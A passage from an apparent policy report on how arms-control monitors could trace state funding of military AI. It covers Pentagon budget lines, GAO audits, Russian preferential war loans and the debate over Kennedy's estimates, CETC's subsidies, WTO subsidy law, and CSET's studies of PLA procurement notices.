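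Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025, would rise even more steeply. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that it would go from $225.9 million in 2026 to as much as $54.6 billion in 2027, a rise of more than 24,000 per cent. The group succeeded an earlier drone programme called Replicator, so this kind of work predates it. Officials also said that the armed services would carry out many of the projects.

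Nearly all of the group's money is for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which accounts for $53.6 billion. Only $4.5 billion of this is for the part closest to AI, the software, interfaces and testing that would let autonomous systems work together. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against drones, and $13.5 billion is for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Counting the whole initiative as AI would overstate the obvious AI component about twelvefold, although some of the drones the initiative buys will no doubt have AI on board.

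Comparing totals from different years can mislead in the same way. The $13.4 billion for 2026 covers only autonomous and remotely operated systems, and the 2027 figure under the same heading is $54 billion. If a monitor took the 2026 figure as spending on "AI and autonomy" and compared it with the 2027 total for both autonomous systems and AI and networks ($54 billion plus $58.5 billion), spending would seem to have grown more than eightfold. Of the $54 billion, $39.2 billion is a multi-year investment from Drone Dominance. The remaining $14.8 billion is about 10 per cent more than the 2026 figure.

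The $39.2 billion would still be a very large increase if Congress approved it. But a monitor has to separate new money from money moved from elsewhere in the budget and money meant to be spent over several years. For the United States, this requires two editions of the budget overview and a list of individual budget lines. Most governments publish nothing comparable for AI. A treaty partner that saw only the headline totals might conclude that an arms race had suddenly begun.

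### Can the department count its own AI work?

Spending disclosures can be no better than the records behind them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's attempt to list its AI projects. The list left out classified projects, and the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing it. The Pentagon also hadn't agreed on common terms for AI work, so two offices could count the same project differently.

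By August 2026 the auditors had closed six of their seven recommendations. The department issued a common vocabulary in 2023 and later produced a plan for collecting data on its AI investments. Closing the inventory recommendation required only a satisfactory plan, not a complete inventory. The remaining recommendation is that the department define what each of its organisations is responsible for in AI. Officials now expect to do this by April 2027.

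A broader audit, GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), suggests that secrecy is not the only reason for the gaps. It examined how the Pentagon's research and engineering office oversees the armed services' work on 14 critical technologies, including AI, that the office named in 2022. AI is also on a newer list of six, announced in November 2025 and given in the Department of War's 2027 overview. One official in the office estimated that its data collection captures only 70 to 80 per cent of the technology projects under way in the armed services. Officials there said that the services did not seem to have a complete view of their own portfolios. They also said that regional military commands were increasingly funding research that neither the services nor the office would necessarily see. Some managers asked people they knew for the missing information.

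Air Force officials saw the problem differently, telling the auditors that the services send plenty of data and that the central office lacks the staff to analyse it. The office is now testing software that extracts investment figures directly from budget submissions, but it has not yet decided how to classify a project that spans two technologies. An autonomous submarine, for instance, might count as AI, robotics or both.

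The 70 to 80 per cent figure is one official's estimate. It refers to projects, not dollars, so the office may know about nearly all the money if the missing projects are mostly small. The figure also covers all the critical technologies, not just AI, but AI is not a minor part of the total. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the audit, lists it among the fields that each received more than $1 billion in 2025.

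Weak accounting adds to the uncertainty. The Defense Department has never received a clean audit opinion, which is an auditor's statement that its accounts are reliable. GAO told Congress in 2026 that this is one of three main obstacles to auditing the US government as a whole. Officials at several civilian agencies also said that AI-related costs were hard to understand, according to beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, which summarises another audit.

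These findings limit what verifiers can infer from an incomplete declaration. If an agreement required the Pentagon to declare its AI projects, a declaration that omitted a fifth of them might be an honest mistake. A rival that discovered an omitted project would be right to ask about it but could not assume the omission was deliberate.

### Research by subject and research by purpose

Defence budget lines omit research that civilian agencies fund. The United States tracks some of this research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research. Each year, participating agencies sort their own spending into subject areas, including AI, and estimate how much AI work falls under other areas, such as robotics or cybersecurity. The first AI figures, published in 2019, covered only non-defence agencies, which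 requested about $970 million for 2020. NITRD's figures also leave out classified research.

A monitor can use NITRD's disclosures to answer the second of the four questions, whether the spending is for AI, but not the third, whether it is military. A grant for recognising objects in aerial images counts as AI whether the eventual user is a forestry service or an air force.

Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, divide their government research budgets among 14 objectives, such as health, energy, agriculture and defence. None of the objectives is AI. The rules try to classify funding by its purpose, regardless of which ministry provides it. If a defence ministry pays for civilian research on weather forecasting, for example, statisticians should record it under the civilian objective. However, they rely on the funder's description of the purpose, so they will normally record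 a science ministry's grant as industrial research if the ministry describes it that way.

Combining statistics on defence research with statistics on AI research does not show how much a government spends on military AI. Suppose a government spends $100 billion on research, including $30 billion for defence and $5 billion for AI. Military AI research could then be anything from zero, if all the AI work is civilian, to $5 billion, if all of it is military. Only a table that classified each project by both subject and purpose would narrow the range. OECD statisticians have experimented with searching the descriptions of individual grants for AI terms, which could supply the classification by subject. The classification by purpose would still depend on each project's stated purpose.

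The OECD's rules also exclude several channels that could fund military AI. Research budgets include grants but not loans that the borrower has to repay, and statisticians report tax relief separately.

### Military purposes in civilian departments

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department announced up to $3 billion for the chipmaker Intel under a programme called Secure Enclave, which will make advanced chips for the armed forces and other government users. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law best known for subsidising commercial chip factories. Officials had expected the Defense Department to pay $2.5 billion towards the programme, but it withdrew, and in March 2024 Congress charged the cost to the Commerce Department's chip fund.

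The award to Intel was easy to find because the Commerce Department named the recipient, the amount and the military purpose, but an analyst adding up spending by department would still have counted it as civilian. In August 2025 the government agreed to convert the award, by then $3.2 billion, and $5.7 billion in unpaid commercial chip grants into shares, which gave it about 10 per cent of Intel. In roughly 18 months, funding for the military programme had gone from a planned defence expense to a civilian grant and then to a state shareholding, although Intel's task had not changed.

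The Energy Department runs both open-science laboratories and the laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. El Capitan, a supercomputer at one of the weapons laboratories, cost about $600 million and mainly simulates nuclear weapons. Readers who check only the Defense Department's budget will miss this spending, but the government's wider total for "national defence" covers the weapons laboratories.

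Spending on a computer is harder to classify when the computer's use changes. Los Alamos National Laboratory inaugurated the Venado supercomputer in 2024, used it for unclassified research and moved it to a classified network in 2025, where scientists from the weapons laboratories can run OpenAI's models on it. The move did not change the purchase record. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' computers and data in a single AI platform, under the name Genesis Mission. Its stated aims include scientific discovery and national security, and a budget line for the platform would not by itself show how much computing went to each.

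The military purpose is public in both departments because officials chose to announce it. These American disclosures therefore show that civilian ministries pay for military computing, but not how often a less open government does so.

### China's public AI research

China does not publish figures that separate civilian from military spending on AI research. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, tried to estimate both for 2018 by combining the civilian funding programmes it could find with much rougher assumptions about the military. When it published the study in December 2019, some American officials and commentators believed the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

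"Chinese Public AI R&D Spending: Provisional Findings" estimates that China's government spent $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion on civilian AI research in 2018 and $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion on defence AI research, or $2 billion to $8.4 billion in all. The paper expresses fair confidence that the total was not in the tens of billions, but much less confidence about the exact level.

The study was useful for showing that a claim was exaggerated, but less useful for attributing spending to military or civilian research, because its estimates span wide ranges. The top of the defence range is nine times the bottom, and the top of the civilian range is a little more than three times the bottom. Combining the lowest defence figure with the highest civilian one gives a military share of 5 per cent, while the opposite combination gives 61 per cent. That range is too wide to support an agreement limiting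 the military share of AI research.

The figures are out of date because they describe a period before large language models became a major expense. In mid-2025, Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion (some $56 billion) coming from the government. This is much larger than CSET's estimate, but the difference does not measure growth, because the forecast covers investment in things like data centres and chips, while CSET estimated research spending. The forecast also does not separate military from civilian spending.

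### Finding $500 million among $410 billion

Private companies now spend far more on computing than any government's AI research programme does. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Each company reports this spending as a total, with little detail about what the money bought. Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well as data centres, and none of the four publishes a list of which customers use which servers.

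If $500 million of this spending served a hidden military AI effort, it would be about 0.12 per cent of the four companies' $410 billion annual total, or roughly 11 hours of their spending. Even if a monitor could predict that total to within 1 per cent, the margin of error would be $4.1 billion, about eight times the hidden sum.

The effort would be sizeable in military terms. At the example programme's rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $500 million buys 200 million chip-hours, enough to run nearly 23,000 chips for a year. That is more than 400 times the computing the example firm uses, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same speed.

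Even a very small part of a budget can be easy to find. The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI "pace setting projects" is $500 million, only 0.03 per cent of a $1.45 trillion budget, but anyone can find it because it has its own entry. Hidden spending is also easier to detect when it is large relative to the spending around it. In a country whose companies spent $5 billion a year on data centres, a hidden $500 million would be a tenth of the total, and a monitor might well notice that the chips and buildings exceeded what local customers could use.

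Adding government and company figures can also count some of the same computing twice. Part of the Pentagon's infrastructure request is for computing that contractors would own and operate. If a cloud company built a data centre for that purpose, the cost could appear in the company's capital spending and the government's payments could appear in the defence budget.

### The example programme, and what finer reporting would add

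If the example programme's home country published everything that the United States does, the defence lines would show nothing about the programme during the training. An account like NITRD's would include the $20 million grant as AI research if the ministry classified it correctly. OECD-style statistics would include the grant under industry or the general advancement of knowledge. Both would omit the $15 million subsidy in the bank loan and, very probably, the free computing time. The disclosures would therefore cover a little over half of the $36 million in state support, and that part would all look civilian. If a listed telecoms company ran the computing centre, its capital spending figure would include the 500 chips but would not identify the firm that borrowed them.

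Governments could make such figures more useful by reporting the user, purpose and computing time for each publicly supported project. The Energy Department already does something similar for open science. Its INCITE programme, which awards time on some of the department's largest unclassified supercomputers, publishes each project's title, lead researcher, institution and allotted computing time. The department publishes no equivalent list for the classified machines, but INCITE shows that a public agency can release these details without halting research.

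For the example programme, disclosing the user's name would help most. A monitor who knew that a firm selling sights to the army had received both the aerial-images grant and 480,000 free chip-hours could connect two records that are now kept separately. The monitor could also check the computing time against similar projects. If those on crops and roads typically used 20,000 chip-hours, the firm would have to explain why it needed 24 times as much, though the reason could be innocent, such as a larger model or a failed first attempt.

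The stated purpose would help least, because the grant's title describes the project accurately and would satisfy most reporting rules. Questions about intended users and training images, like those in a declaration modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be harder to evade. But public answers would reveal honest companies' product plans to their competitors, so governments would probably insist on sharing the answers only in confidence. The firm could also keep its name off the public list by having a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name apply for the chips, unless the rules required applicants to identify their owners.

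## Company accounts and bank data: state firms, subsidies and preferential loans

The accounts of companies and banks can show who received money when a budget gives only a total. They may also be the only financial records of a preferential loan, since the money goes from a bank to a firm without passing through a ministry.

### What a cheap loan hides

If a state bank lends an arms firm 10 billion roubles at 3 per cent a year when the market rate is 8 per cent, the firm saves 0.5 billion roubles a year. That saving appears in the budget if the government compensates the bank, but nothing appears if the government orders the bank to lend. In both cases the firm has 10 billion roubles to spend.

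The state side gives up 0.5 billion each year, as long as the firm repays the loan. The 10 billion loan better indicates how much the firm can build. If the firm fails and the government repays the bank, the whole 10 billion becomes public spending, perhaps years after the weapons left the factory. Economists call this possible debt a contingent liability, and Econbrowser's *The Russian Economy* (2025) discusses Russia's wartime loans in those terms.

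Even the 0.5 billion depends on an estimate of the market rate. Banks might charge an average company 8 per cent but an arms manufacturer with a record of missed payments 15 per cent. The same loan would save that manufacturer 1.2 billion a year.

### Kennedy's study of Russian lending

Kennedy (2025) argues in *Russia's Hidden War Debt* that Moscow has used such loans to pay for much of its war in Ukraine. It had already used this method from about 2011, when the state began guaranteeing bank loans to arms manufacturers because a rearmament plan had left most of its spending for later years. By 2016 the firms owed about 1.2 trillion roubles and could not repay roughly two-thirds of it, so the government paid the banks from a classified part of the budget. The finance minister told parliament that the loans had allowed rearmament "within the allocations provided in the budget". The scheme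 was publicly known, and the economist Julian Cooper pointed out in 2013 that it made real military spending higher than the budget showed. But the cost did not reach the budget until about five years after the borrowing began.

Some banks lost money on these loans and became reluctant to lend more. In December 2021 the Kremlin introduced a law requiring the banks that handle defence contracts to give contractors and subcontractors preferential loans on terms set by the government. President Putin signed it on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began.

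Russian companies' debts had grown slowly for years, but between July 2022 and November 2024 they rose by 36.6 trillion roubles ($446 billion), or 71 per cent. That was 1.9 times the defence budget for the same 29 months and seven times what the government borrowed. Starting in July 2023, Russia's central bank raised its key interest rate from 7.5 to 21 per cent to slow the lending. Firms that borrowed at market rates cut back, but those with preferential loans kept borrowing.

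To find out who the borrowers were, Kennedy used the Bank of Russia's figures for rouble loans to 78 industries. He began with four that analysts traditionally use to follow arms production: chemicals, metal products, electronics, and vehicles other than cars. He added 12 that an army at war would need, including construction, wholesale trade, land transport, oil refining, software and scientific research. He then looked for industries whose debts had grown by more than $300 million and more than 3.5 per cent from August to October 2024, when market borrowing had stalled. Fifteen of his 16 industries met both criteria, compared with 8 of the other 62, and he dropped the one that did not, warehousing. Since mid-2022, debt in the 15 war-related industries had grown 2.7 times as fast as in the other 63.

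Choosing industries partly because they borrowed heavily, and then finding that they borrowed heavily, is slightly circular. But the test removed only one industry, so this circularity cannot explain much of the difference. A bigger problem is that an industry total includes loans for fertiliser as well as explosives. Kennedy assumed that all the new debt in the four arms industries was for the war. For the other 11, he made one estimate assuming that 100 per cent was for the war and another assuming 50 per cent. The last two rows below extend his arithmetic to lower shares.

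| Share of new debt in the 11 other industries that was for the war | War lending, trillion roubles | Compared with the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Kennedy's high estimate) | 23 | 118% |
| 50% (Kennedy's low estimate) | 14 | 72% |
| 25% | 9 | 49% |
| None | 5 | 26% |

The four arms industries account for only about 5 trillion roubles. Kennedy's conclusion that hidden lending was roughly as large as the defence budget therefore depends mainly on how builders, wholesalers, hauliers and refiners used their loans.

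### The Bank of Russia and other critics

Kennedy's summary, published in January 2025, a month before the full study, estimated compulsory war loans at $210 billion to $250 billion, according to the Kyiv Post. The Bank of Russia rejected the analysis. bne IntelliNews' *No, Russia is not facing a banking crisis* (2025) reports that the bank said corporate borrowing had risen by $300 billion since 2022, not the $415 billion in the summary. The bank also said that much of the rise came from companies replacing foreign-currency loans with rouble loans, and that most subsidised lending had gone to property, construction and trade.

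Kolyandr and Prokopenko, in *No, Russia is not on the verge of a banking crisis*, use the central bank's figures to make a fuller case against the summary. They attribute about two-thirds of the $300 billion to the change of currency. They also object to adding the loans to official military spending, because the budget already includes the interest subsidies. They argue that civilian production would have suffered visibly if the war took 16 per cent of national output.

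The argument about currencies is only partly convincing. When a company repays a lender abroad and borrows the same amount in Moscow, domestic lending rises although the company owes no more. But *Strong growth in Russian bank lending continued last year* (2025), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, puts the fall in companies' foreign debt between mid-2022 and the end of 2024 at about $122 billion. Companies paid off some of that from their own cash, so domestic loans replaced less than that, well short of the $200 billion implied by Kolyandr and Prokopenko's two-thirds estimate.

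The rest would have to come from foreign-currency loans that Russian banks converted into roubles. Such a conversion increases a company's rouble debt, which Kennedy's industry figures measure, without increasing its total debt. The objection is therefore stronger against his estimate of war lending than against the overall rise of 36.6 trillion roubles.

Kennedy and the critics are measuring different things when they disagree about double counting. In the earlier example, the critics are right that a budget which compensates the bank already includes the 0.5 billion. It does not include the 10 billion, and Kennedy is right that the firm can spend that money. But adding the 10 billion to military spending also counts some purchases twice. An arms firm may borrow to build a tank, receive the price from the defence ministry a year later and then repay the bank. The Bank of Russia's *Corporate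 loan portfolio to return to moderate growth rates in 2025* (2025) reports that firms used payments under government contracts to reduce their debts in late 2024. The Bank of Russia's *Corporate lending growth slows in January as usual* (2026) describes the same seasonal pattern.

Kennedy's count ends in November, just before most of these payments arrive, but this has little effect on his total. The Bank of Russia's *Corporate and consumer lending expectedly cool in December* (2025) reports that company loans fell by only 0.2 per cent in December 2024 and attributes the fall to repayments in foreign currency.

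His test for August to October 2024 is easier to challenge. It treats borrowing that continued despite high interest rates as a sign of state-directed war loans. The Bank of Russia's *Corporate lending continues its rapid growth in 2024 Q3* (2024) instead attributes most of the growth between July and September to developers drawing on finance for housing and large companies completing investment projects they had already begun. Housing has little to do with the war. The investment projects might include an arms factory, but the central bank does not list them.

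The two sides' estimates of how much arms manufacturers owe are fairly close. BOFIT estimates that the industries directly supporting the war, which it defines as defence production and some research, accounted for a little under 10 per cent of all company loans at the end of 2024, or at most 8.8 trillion roubles. Kennedy's growth figures for his four arms industries imply a total debt of about 8.7 trillion. The definitions are not identical, but the main disagreement is clearly about other borrowers. Kolyandr and Prokopenko list trade, transport, construction and petroleum among the largest new borrowers and regard them as mostly civilian, while Kennedy counts much of the same borrowing as war-related.

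Industry figures show when debt grew and in which industries, but not whether a builder's loan paid for flats or fortifications, or whether the bank was free to refuse. A list of loans made under the 2022 law would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one. According to Kennedy, even the Bank of Russia lacks comprehensive data on preferential lending, and it had relaxed its reporting rules for defence loans before the invasion. The evidence supports hidden lending of several trillion roubles, but does not establish that this lending matched the defence budget.

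*Russian economy spring 2025 update* (2025), from SITE, a research institute in Stockholm, describes the loans as state-directed and implicitly guaranteed. It cites Kennedy for this, so it is not independent evidence for his estimate.

### Later evidence from interest rates

Bruegel (2025), a research centre in Brussels, measured company loans across all industries instead of choosing some. It extended the growth in these loans between February 2019 and June 2022 in a straight line to August 2025 and compared the result with actual lending that month. Actual lending was 13.6 trillion roubles higher, a gap equal to 6.2 per cent of that year's expected output. Unlike Kennedy's 36.6 trillion, this figure excludes the growth that would have been normal before the war. But the straight line does not allow for higher wartime inflation, and the gap includes civilian borrowing.

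The Atlantic Council's *Russia will sacrifice its civilian economy on the altar of the war effort* (2026) provides more useful evidence by comparing the interest rates that different industries paid. During the seven months when the key rate stood at 21 per cent, retailers and wholesalers paid an average of 24.9 per cent on long-term loans, while manufacturers paid 12.2 per cent. On a loan of 10 billion roubles, that is a difference of 1.27 billion roubles a year in interest. Over three years, each percentage point on the key rate added 1.13 points to the long-term rates of retailers and wholesalers but only 0.2 points to those of manufacturers.

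Interest rates are better evidence than loan volumes here, because a firm can have many innocent reasons to borrow more but few to pay half the market rate. The figures support Kennedy's claim that some borrowers were protected from high rates. They also cast doubt on his decision to count wholesale trade as a war-related industry, since wholesalers as a group seem to have paid the full market rate. A few favoured importers of drone parts could still have paid less without it showing in the average.

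The protection did not cover all of a manufacturer's debts, since manufacturers' short-term rates followed the key rate almost exactly. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia's economy faces only bad options* similarly describes arms firms with unpaid bills and loss-making contracts that face market rates above 20 per cent on loans for their daily operations. Cheap credit thus seems to have gone mainly into factories and equipment. These were not necessarily for weapons, because BOFIT notes that Russia also subsidises loans to companies in various branches of manufacturing.

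Growth in company debt slowed from 17.9 per cent in 2024 to 11.8 per cent in 2025, according to the central bank and Interfax's *Lending to Russian economy falls 0.4% due to one-off factors in Dec* (2026), though the two measures may not cover exactly the same debts. The war-linked share of lending has nevertheless increased, from 48 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent by 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. War-linked industries already had almost half of all loans before the invasion, so the category must include a great deal of ordinary business.

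Bruegel calculates that the debts of Russian computer-programming and consultancy firms, the industry closest to AI, were 8.6 times as high in October 2025 as in February 2022, while company debt as a whole had not quite doubled. No other industry's debt in the comparison grew nearly as fast. A developer of target-recognition software would fall into this category, and Kennedy counts the industry as war-related. But the borrowing could have a civilian explanation. Western software suppliers left Russia after the invasion, and in March 2022 the government offered technology companies loans at no more than 3 per cent to help replace them. Debt can also multiply quickly when an industry has borrowed little before. The rise alone would justify examining individual firms, but not accusing any of them.

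### CETC: subsidies in a company's accounts

Individual firms' accounts are more specific. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned enterprise, resembles a much larger version of the example firm. It makes radars and other military electronics and controls Hikvision, one of the largest producers of surveillance cameras. Tian and Su reproduce the list of government subsidies from CETC's accounts. The subsidies totalled 3.26 billion yuan in 2018 and 3.33 billion (about $480 million) in 2019.

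Two headings make up 93 per cent of the list's total for CETC in 2019: 1.63 billion yuan of returned tax and 1.49 billion of "project grants". The list does not name the projects, though it itemises much smaller sums, such as 3.25 million yuan in postdoctoral awards and 1.34 million for safety at work.

A prospectus for CETC's bonds names three of the bodies that paid subsidies in 2018: the defence industry regulator, the industry ministry and the national planning commission. Tian and Su regard the regulator's grants as clearly military and think the other two bodies probably paid for civilian projects. They don't give a separate amount for each body, and the regulator is administratively part of the industry ministry.

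All the Chinese arms companies that Tian and Su identified sell to both civilian and military customers. A grant for a better radar chip may help a company sell both weather radars and air-defence radars, and no accounting rule determines how much of the grant belongs to each. SIPRI used to estimate the military share by assuming that arms production made up at most a third of Chinese industry and that half of the subsidies to arms production helped factories convert to civilian work. This left 16.5 per cent of all industrial subsidies as military. SIPRI set the figure to zero from 2010, reasoning that the arms companies had become profitable.

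Tian and Su found that some subsidies had continued, and in 2016 these reportedly amounted to more than half of the net profits of six arms companies. They still left the subsidies out of their national estimate because they could not separate the military part and thought it was small. That is reasonable for a national total, of which CETC's subsidies are only 0.2 per cent, but the amounts are large for someone monitoring military AI. The example programme's $20 million grant would be about 9 per cent of CETC's project grants in 2019, and could go unnoticed within that single line of the accounts.

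Consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries, also omit loans within the group. If a parent borrows 1 billion yuan from a state bank and lends it to an unlisted research institute that it owns, the group's accounts show the bank loan but not that the money went to the institute. A monitor would need the institute's own accounts, which may be unpublished.

### Guidance funds and below-market finance

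Subsidy lists like CETC's also omit most state purchases of shares. By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds, by CSET's count. Their combined target was 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised less than half of that, so their announced sizes are a poor measure of what they can spend.

The best-known national fund invests in computer chips. Its third round, in 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan. The finance ministry supplied about 17 per cent, and six large state banks together supplied about a third. The state budget could therefore reveal only a small part of the money. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, with the chip fund as one of its two founding partners. Two months later officials announced a venture fund intended to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors for AI and other new technologies.

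China's company registers often show who owns a firm, but state money may pass through several funds before reaching it. Suppose a national fund owns 30 per cent of a provincial fund, which owns 20 per cent of a drone-software company. The national fund's indirect share is only 6 per cent, and the software company's list of shareholders names only the provincial fund. A patient analyst can trace the chain, but it shows only that the state helped to finance the company, which is also true of a great many Chinese companies with no military business.

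It is also hard to say how much of an investment is a subsidy. If private investors would demand a return of 10 per cent a year and a state fund accepts 2 per cent, the subsidy on a stake of 1 billion yuan is 80 million yuan a year. But young technology companies often make losses for years, and private investors accept this in the hope of large profits later. A state fund that accepts low returns at first may be doing the same.

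Economists at the OECD have developed methods for finding such support in companies' published accounts. For loans, they use a firm's profits and debts to estimate its credit rating, then estimate the interest rate a commercial lender would charge a firm with that rating. The difference between interest at that rate and the interest the firm actually paid is their estimate of the subsidy. For shares, they compare the firm's returns with those private shareholders would normally require. A 2019 study of 21 large chip companies from several countries found more than $50 billion of government support of all kinds between 2014 and 2018.

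This approach can detect a cheap loan that does not appear in any budget, so it is more useful than budgets for answering the first of the monitor's four questions. It does not help with attribution, because the interest rate is the same whether the borrower spends the money on chips for cars or for missiles.

### Can trade law expose the money?

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have accepted a definition of a subsidy that covers more than most budgets record. It includes grants, loans, shares, guarantees, tax relief and services provided below the market price. It also includes loans that a government "entrusts or directs" a private bank to make. An order to lend 10 billion roubles at 3 per cent would therefore count even if the government paid the bank nothing. The benefit would be measured against a comparable commercial loan.

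WTO members must regularly notify the organisation of subsidies that favour particular firms or industries, and state their purpose and amount. About half of members have typically missed the deadlines. A notification usually describes a whole scheme and need not name the recipients. The example programme's grant might appear within a national fund for industrial research, and the notification would then be accurate but give a monitor almost no information.

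Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". Lawyers disagree about whether this exception extends to the separate agreement on subsidies. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could review some uses of Article XXI. That case concerned blocked trade routes and did not establish that a government must disclose its military accounts.

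The dispute over Boeing and Airbus shows what tracing dual-use money involves when governments bring a trade case. In 2004 the United States and the European Union each complained to the World Trade Organization about the other's support for its aircraft manufacturer. The European side argued that research money from NASA and the Pentagon had helped Boeing develop civilian airliners, including the 787, which is built mostly from lightweight composites. It estimated that American subsidies to Boeing's airliner business totalled about $19 billion between 1989 and 2006. In 2011 the WTO panel found at least $5.3 billion in subsidies, about half of it from NASA.

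To decide which research payments were subsidies, the WTO panel asked whether Boeing had done the work mainly for its own benefit or the government's. It treated the Pentagon's ordinary research contracts as purchases, but found that jointly funded projects on dual-use technology could be subsidies because Boeing could use the results in its airliners. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that these projects, and NASA's contracts, could be subsidies. But it set aside the panel's reasoning and compared them to joint ventures in which the government had accepted poor terms.

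The American complaint was mainly about preferential loans. European governments had lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft, which the company repaid from sales, so if a model sold poorly, it might never repay the full amount. Even though both sides had the loan contracts, they disagreed about how much interest a private lender would have charged for taking that risk.

A monitor of military AI would have to trace money the other way, from civilian research into weapons. It could still usefully ask, as the panel did in the Boeing case, who the work was mainly for. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could check the stated purpose against the product. But the Boeing panel could compare the research with airliners on public sale, and the complainants had help from Airbus's engineers. A monitor investigating a secret weapon would have neither advantage. Even with these advantages,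 the Boeing case took more than seven years from the first complaint to the 2012 ruling.

To win a subsidy case under trade law, a government normally has to show that the subsidy hurt its own producers, for example by taking their sales. A recognition model that an army uses only in its own drones takes no sales from foreign exporters, so there might be no case to bring.

### What accounts would show of the example programme

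Suppose the example firm publishes detailed accounts under international accounting standards. The $20 million from the science ministry would appear among its government grants, perhaps combined with others. The standards also require a firm to treat the benefit of a below-market government loan as a grant. If the firm treated the state bank as part of the government, it would record about $13 million, the present value of saving $3 million a year for five years. The free computing time might appear only as a sentence about help from the city, or not at all. A careful reader could thus find about $33 million of the state support, far more than appears in any budget, but nothing in the accounts would show that it paid for military AI.

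If the firm did not report the loan's benefit, a monitor could try the OECD's method. Suppose the firm also owes $300 million to commercial banks at 5 per cent. Its interest bill is then $17 million on total debts of $400 million, an average of 4.25 per cent. At a market rate of 5 per cent the bill would be $20 million, so the estimated saving is $3 million, the correct figure. But if the monitor's estimate of the market rate is wrong by one percentage point, the result changes by $4 million. The monitor could then miss the subsidy completely or estimate it at more than double its true size.

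National bank statistics would not help detect a programme this small. The $100 million loan is a third of the minimum borrowing Kennedy required for an entire industry to pass his test, and about 0.02 per cent of the rise in Russian company debt he measured.

The bank's file on the loan would contain much better evidence. Banks usually ask what a loan is for, and their records show where the borrower sends the money. Unlike a payment for new lenses, a payment to a contractor for labelling 200,000 photographs of tanks would not fit work on the port cameras. Without access to this file, a monitor might learn most from the firm's published accounts, if they report sales of the army sights separately from sales of the cameras. That would identify the firm as a military supplier and give the monitor a reason to find out what else the army buys from it.

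## Procurement notices: tracing military buyers to civilian suppliers

Armies advertise much of what they want to buy to attract competing bids, and they often announce who won. A monitor can use these announcements to identify military suppliers, then look for civilian funding those suppliers have received. This reverses the search through budgets and company accounts, where the monitor starts with the money and must work out whether its purpose is military.

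### From a notice to a supplier

A purchase can leave two public documents. The tender request describes what the army wants, sometimes with a budget and a deadline, and the award notice names the winner and often gives the price. The monitor collects as many of both as possible, picks out those about AI and finds out who owns each winner. Finally, it looks for the winner and its owners in lists of research grants, the holdings of state funds and the subsidy tables in company accounts.

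CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has published three studies of procurement documents from the PLA, China's armed forces. The earliest, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), searched the titles of 18,354 public contracts from April to November 2020 for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. But "learning" had matched military education as well as machine learning, and many "automatic" devices were ordinary factory machinery. The researchers discarded 180 contracts, leaving 343, or 1.9 per cent of the total.

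The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used a much longer list of terms and also had a language model classify each notice. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The study's definition covers anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, including specialised chips and data labelling, so some of the contracts it counted may have little to do with AI.

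They then used company websites and business registers to look up the owners of the 439 organisations with at least two contracts. Many of these organisations were subsidiaries of the same groups, and crediting each subsidiary's contracts to its parent reduced the number to 338.

### Who won the PLA's AI contracts

The 2025 study covers 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, with 1,560 different winners. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly 0.1 per cent of China's official defence budget for the two years. The table covers the 338 repeat winners. The number of state-owned enterprises and their approximate number of contracts are calculated from other figures in the study.

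| Type of winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value, $ million | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | $161,438 |

Firms reporting no state ownership made up 72 per cent of the repeat winners but received 26 per cent of the disclosed money. State-owned enterprises received 63 per cent. CETC, the electronics group whose accounts list billions of yuan in subsidies, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92.

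The notices also revealed military suppliers that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had missed or rated as less risky. The institute keeps a public list of Chinese universities and rates the risk that their work helps the armed forces. Of the 51 universities with at least two of the PLA's AI contracts, 14 were rated medium or low and eight were not listed. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

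### Limits of the counts

All these figures come from public notices. In the 2020 collection, which included tender requests as well as awards, about a quarter of the 66,207 notices were marked "confidential" or "secret". The most expensive AI contract with a published price was worth only $3 million, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the largest projects were probably classified.

The 2025 study lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so it compares only May to December of each year. The number of AI awards in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent reported in the study. The disclosed value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. The PLA may have bought more AI, or it may have published a larger share of its purchases.

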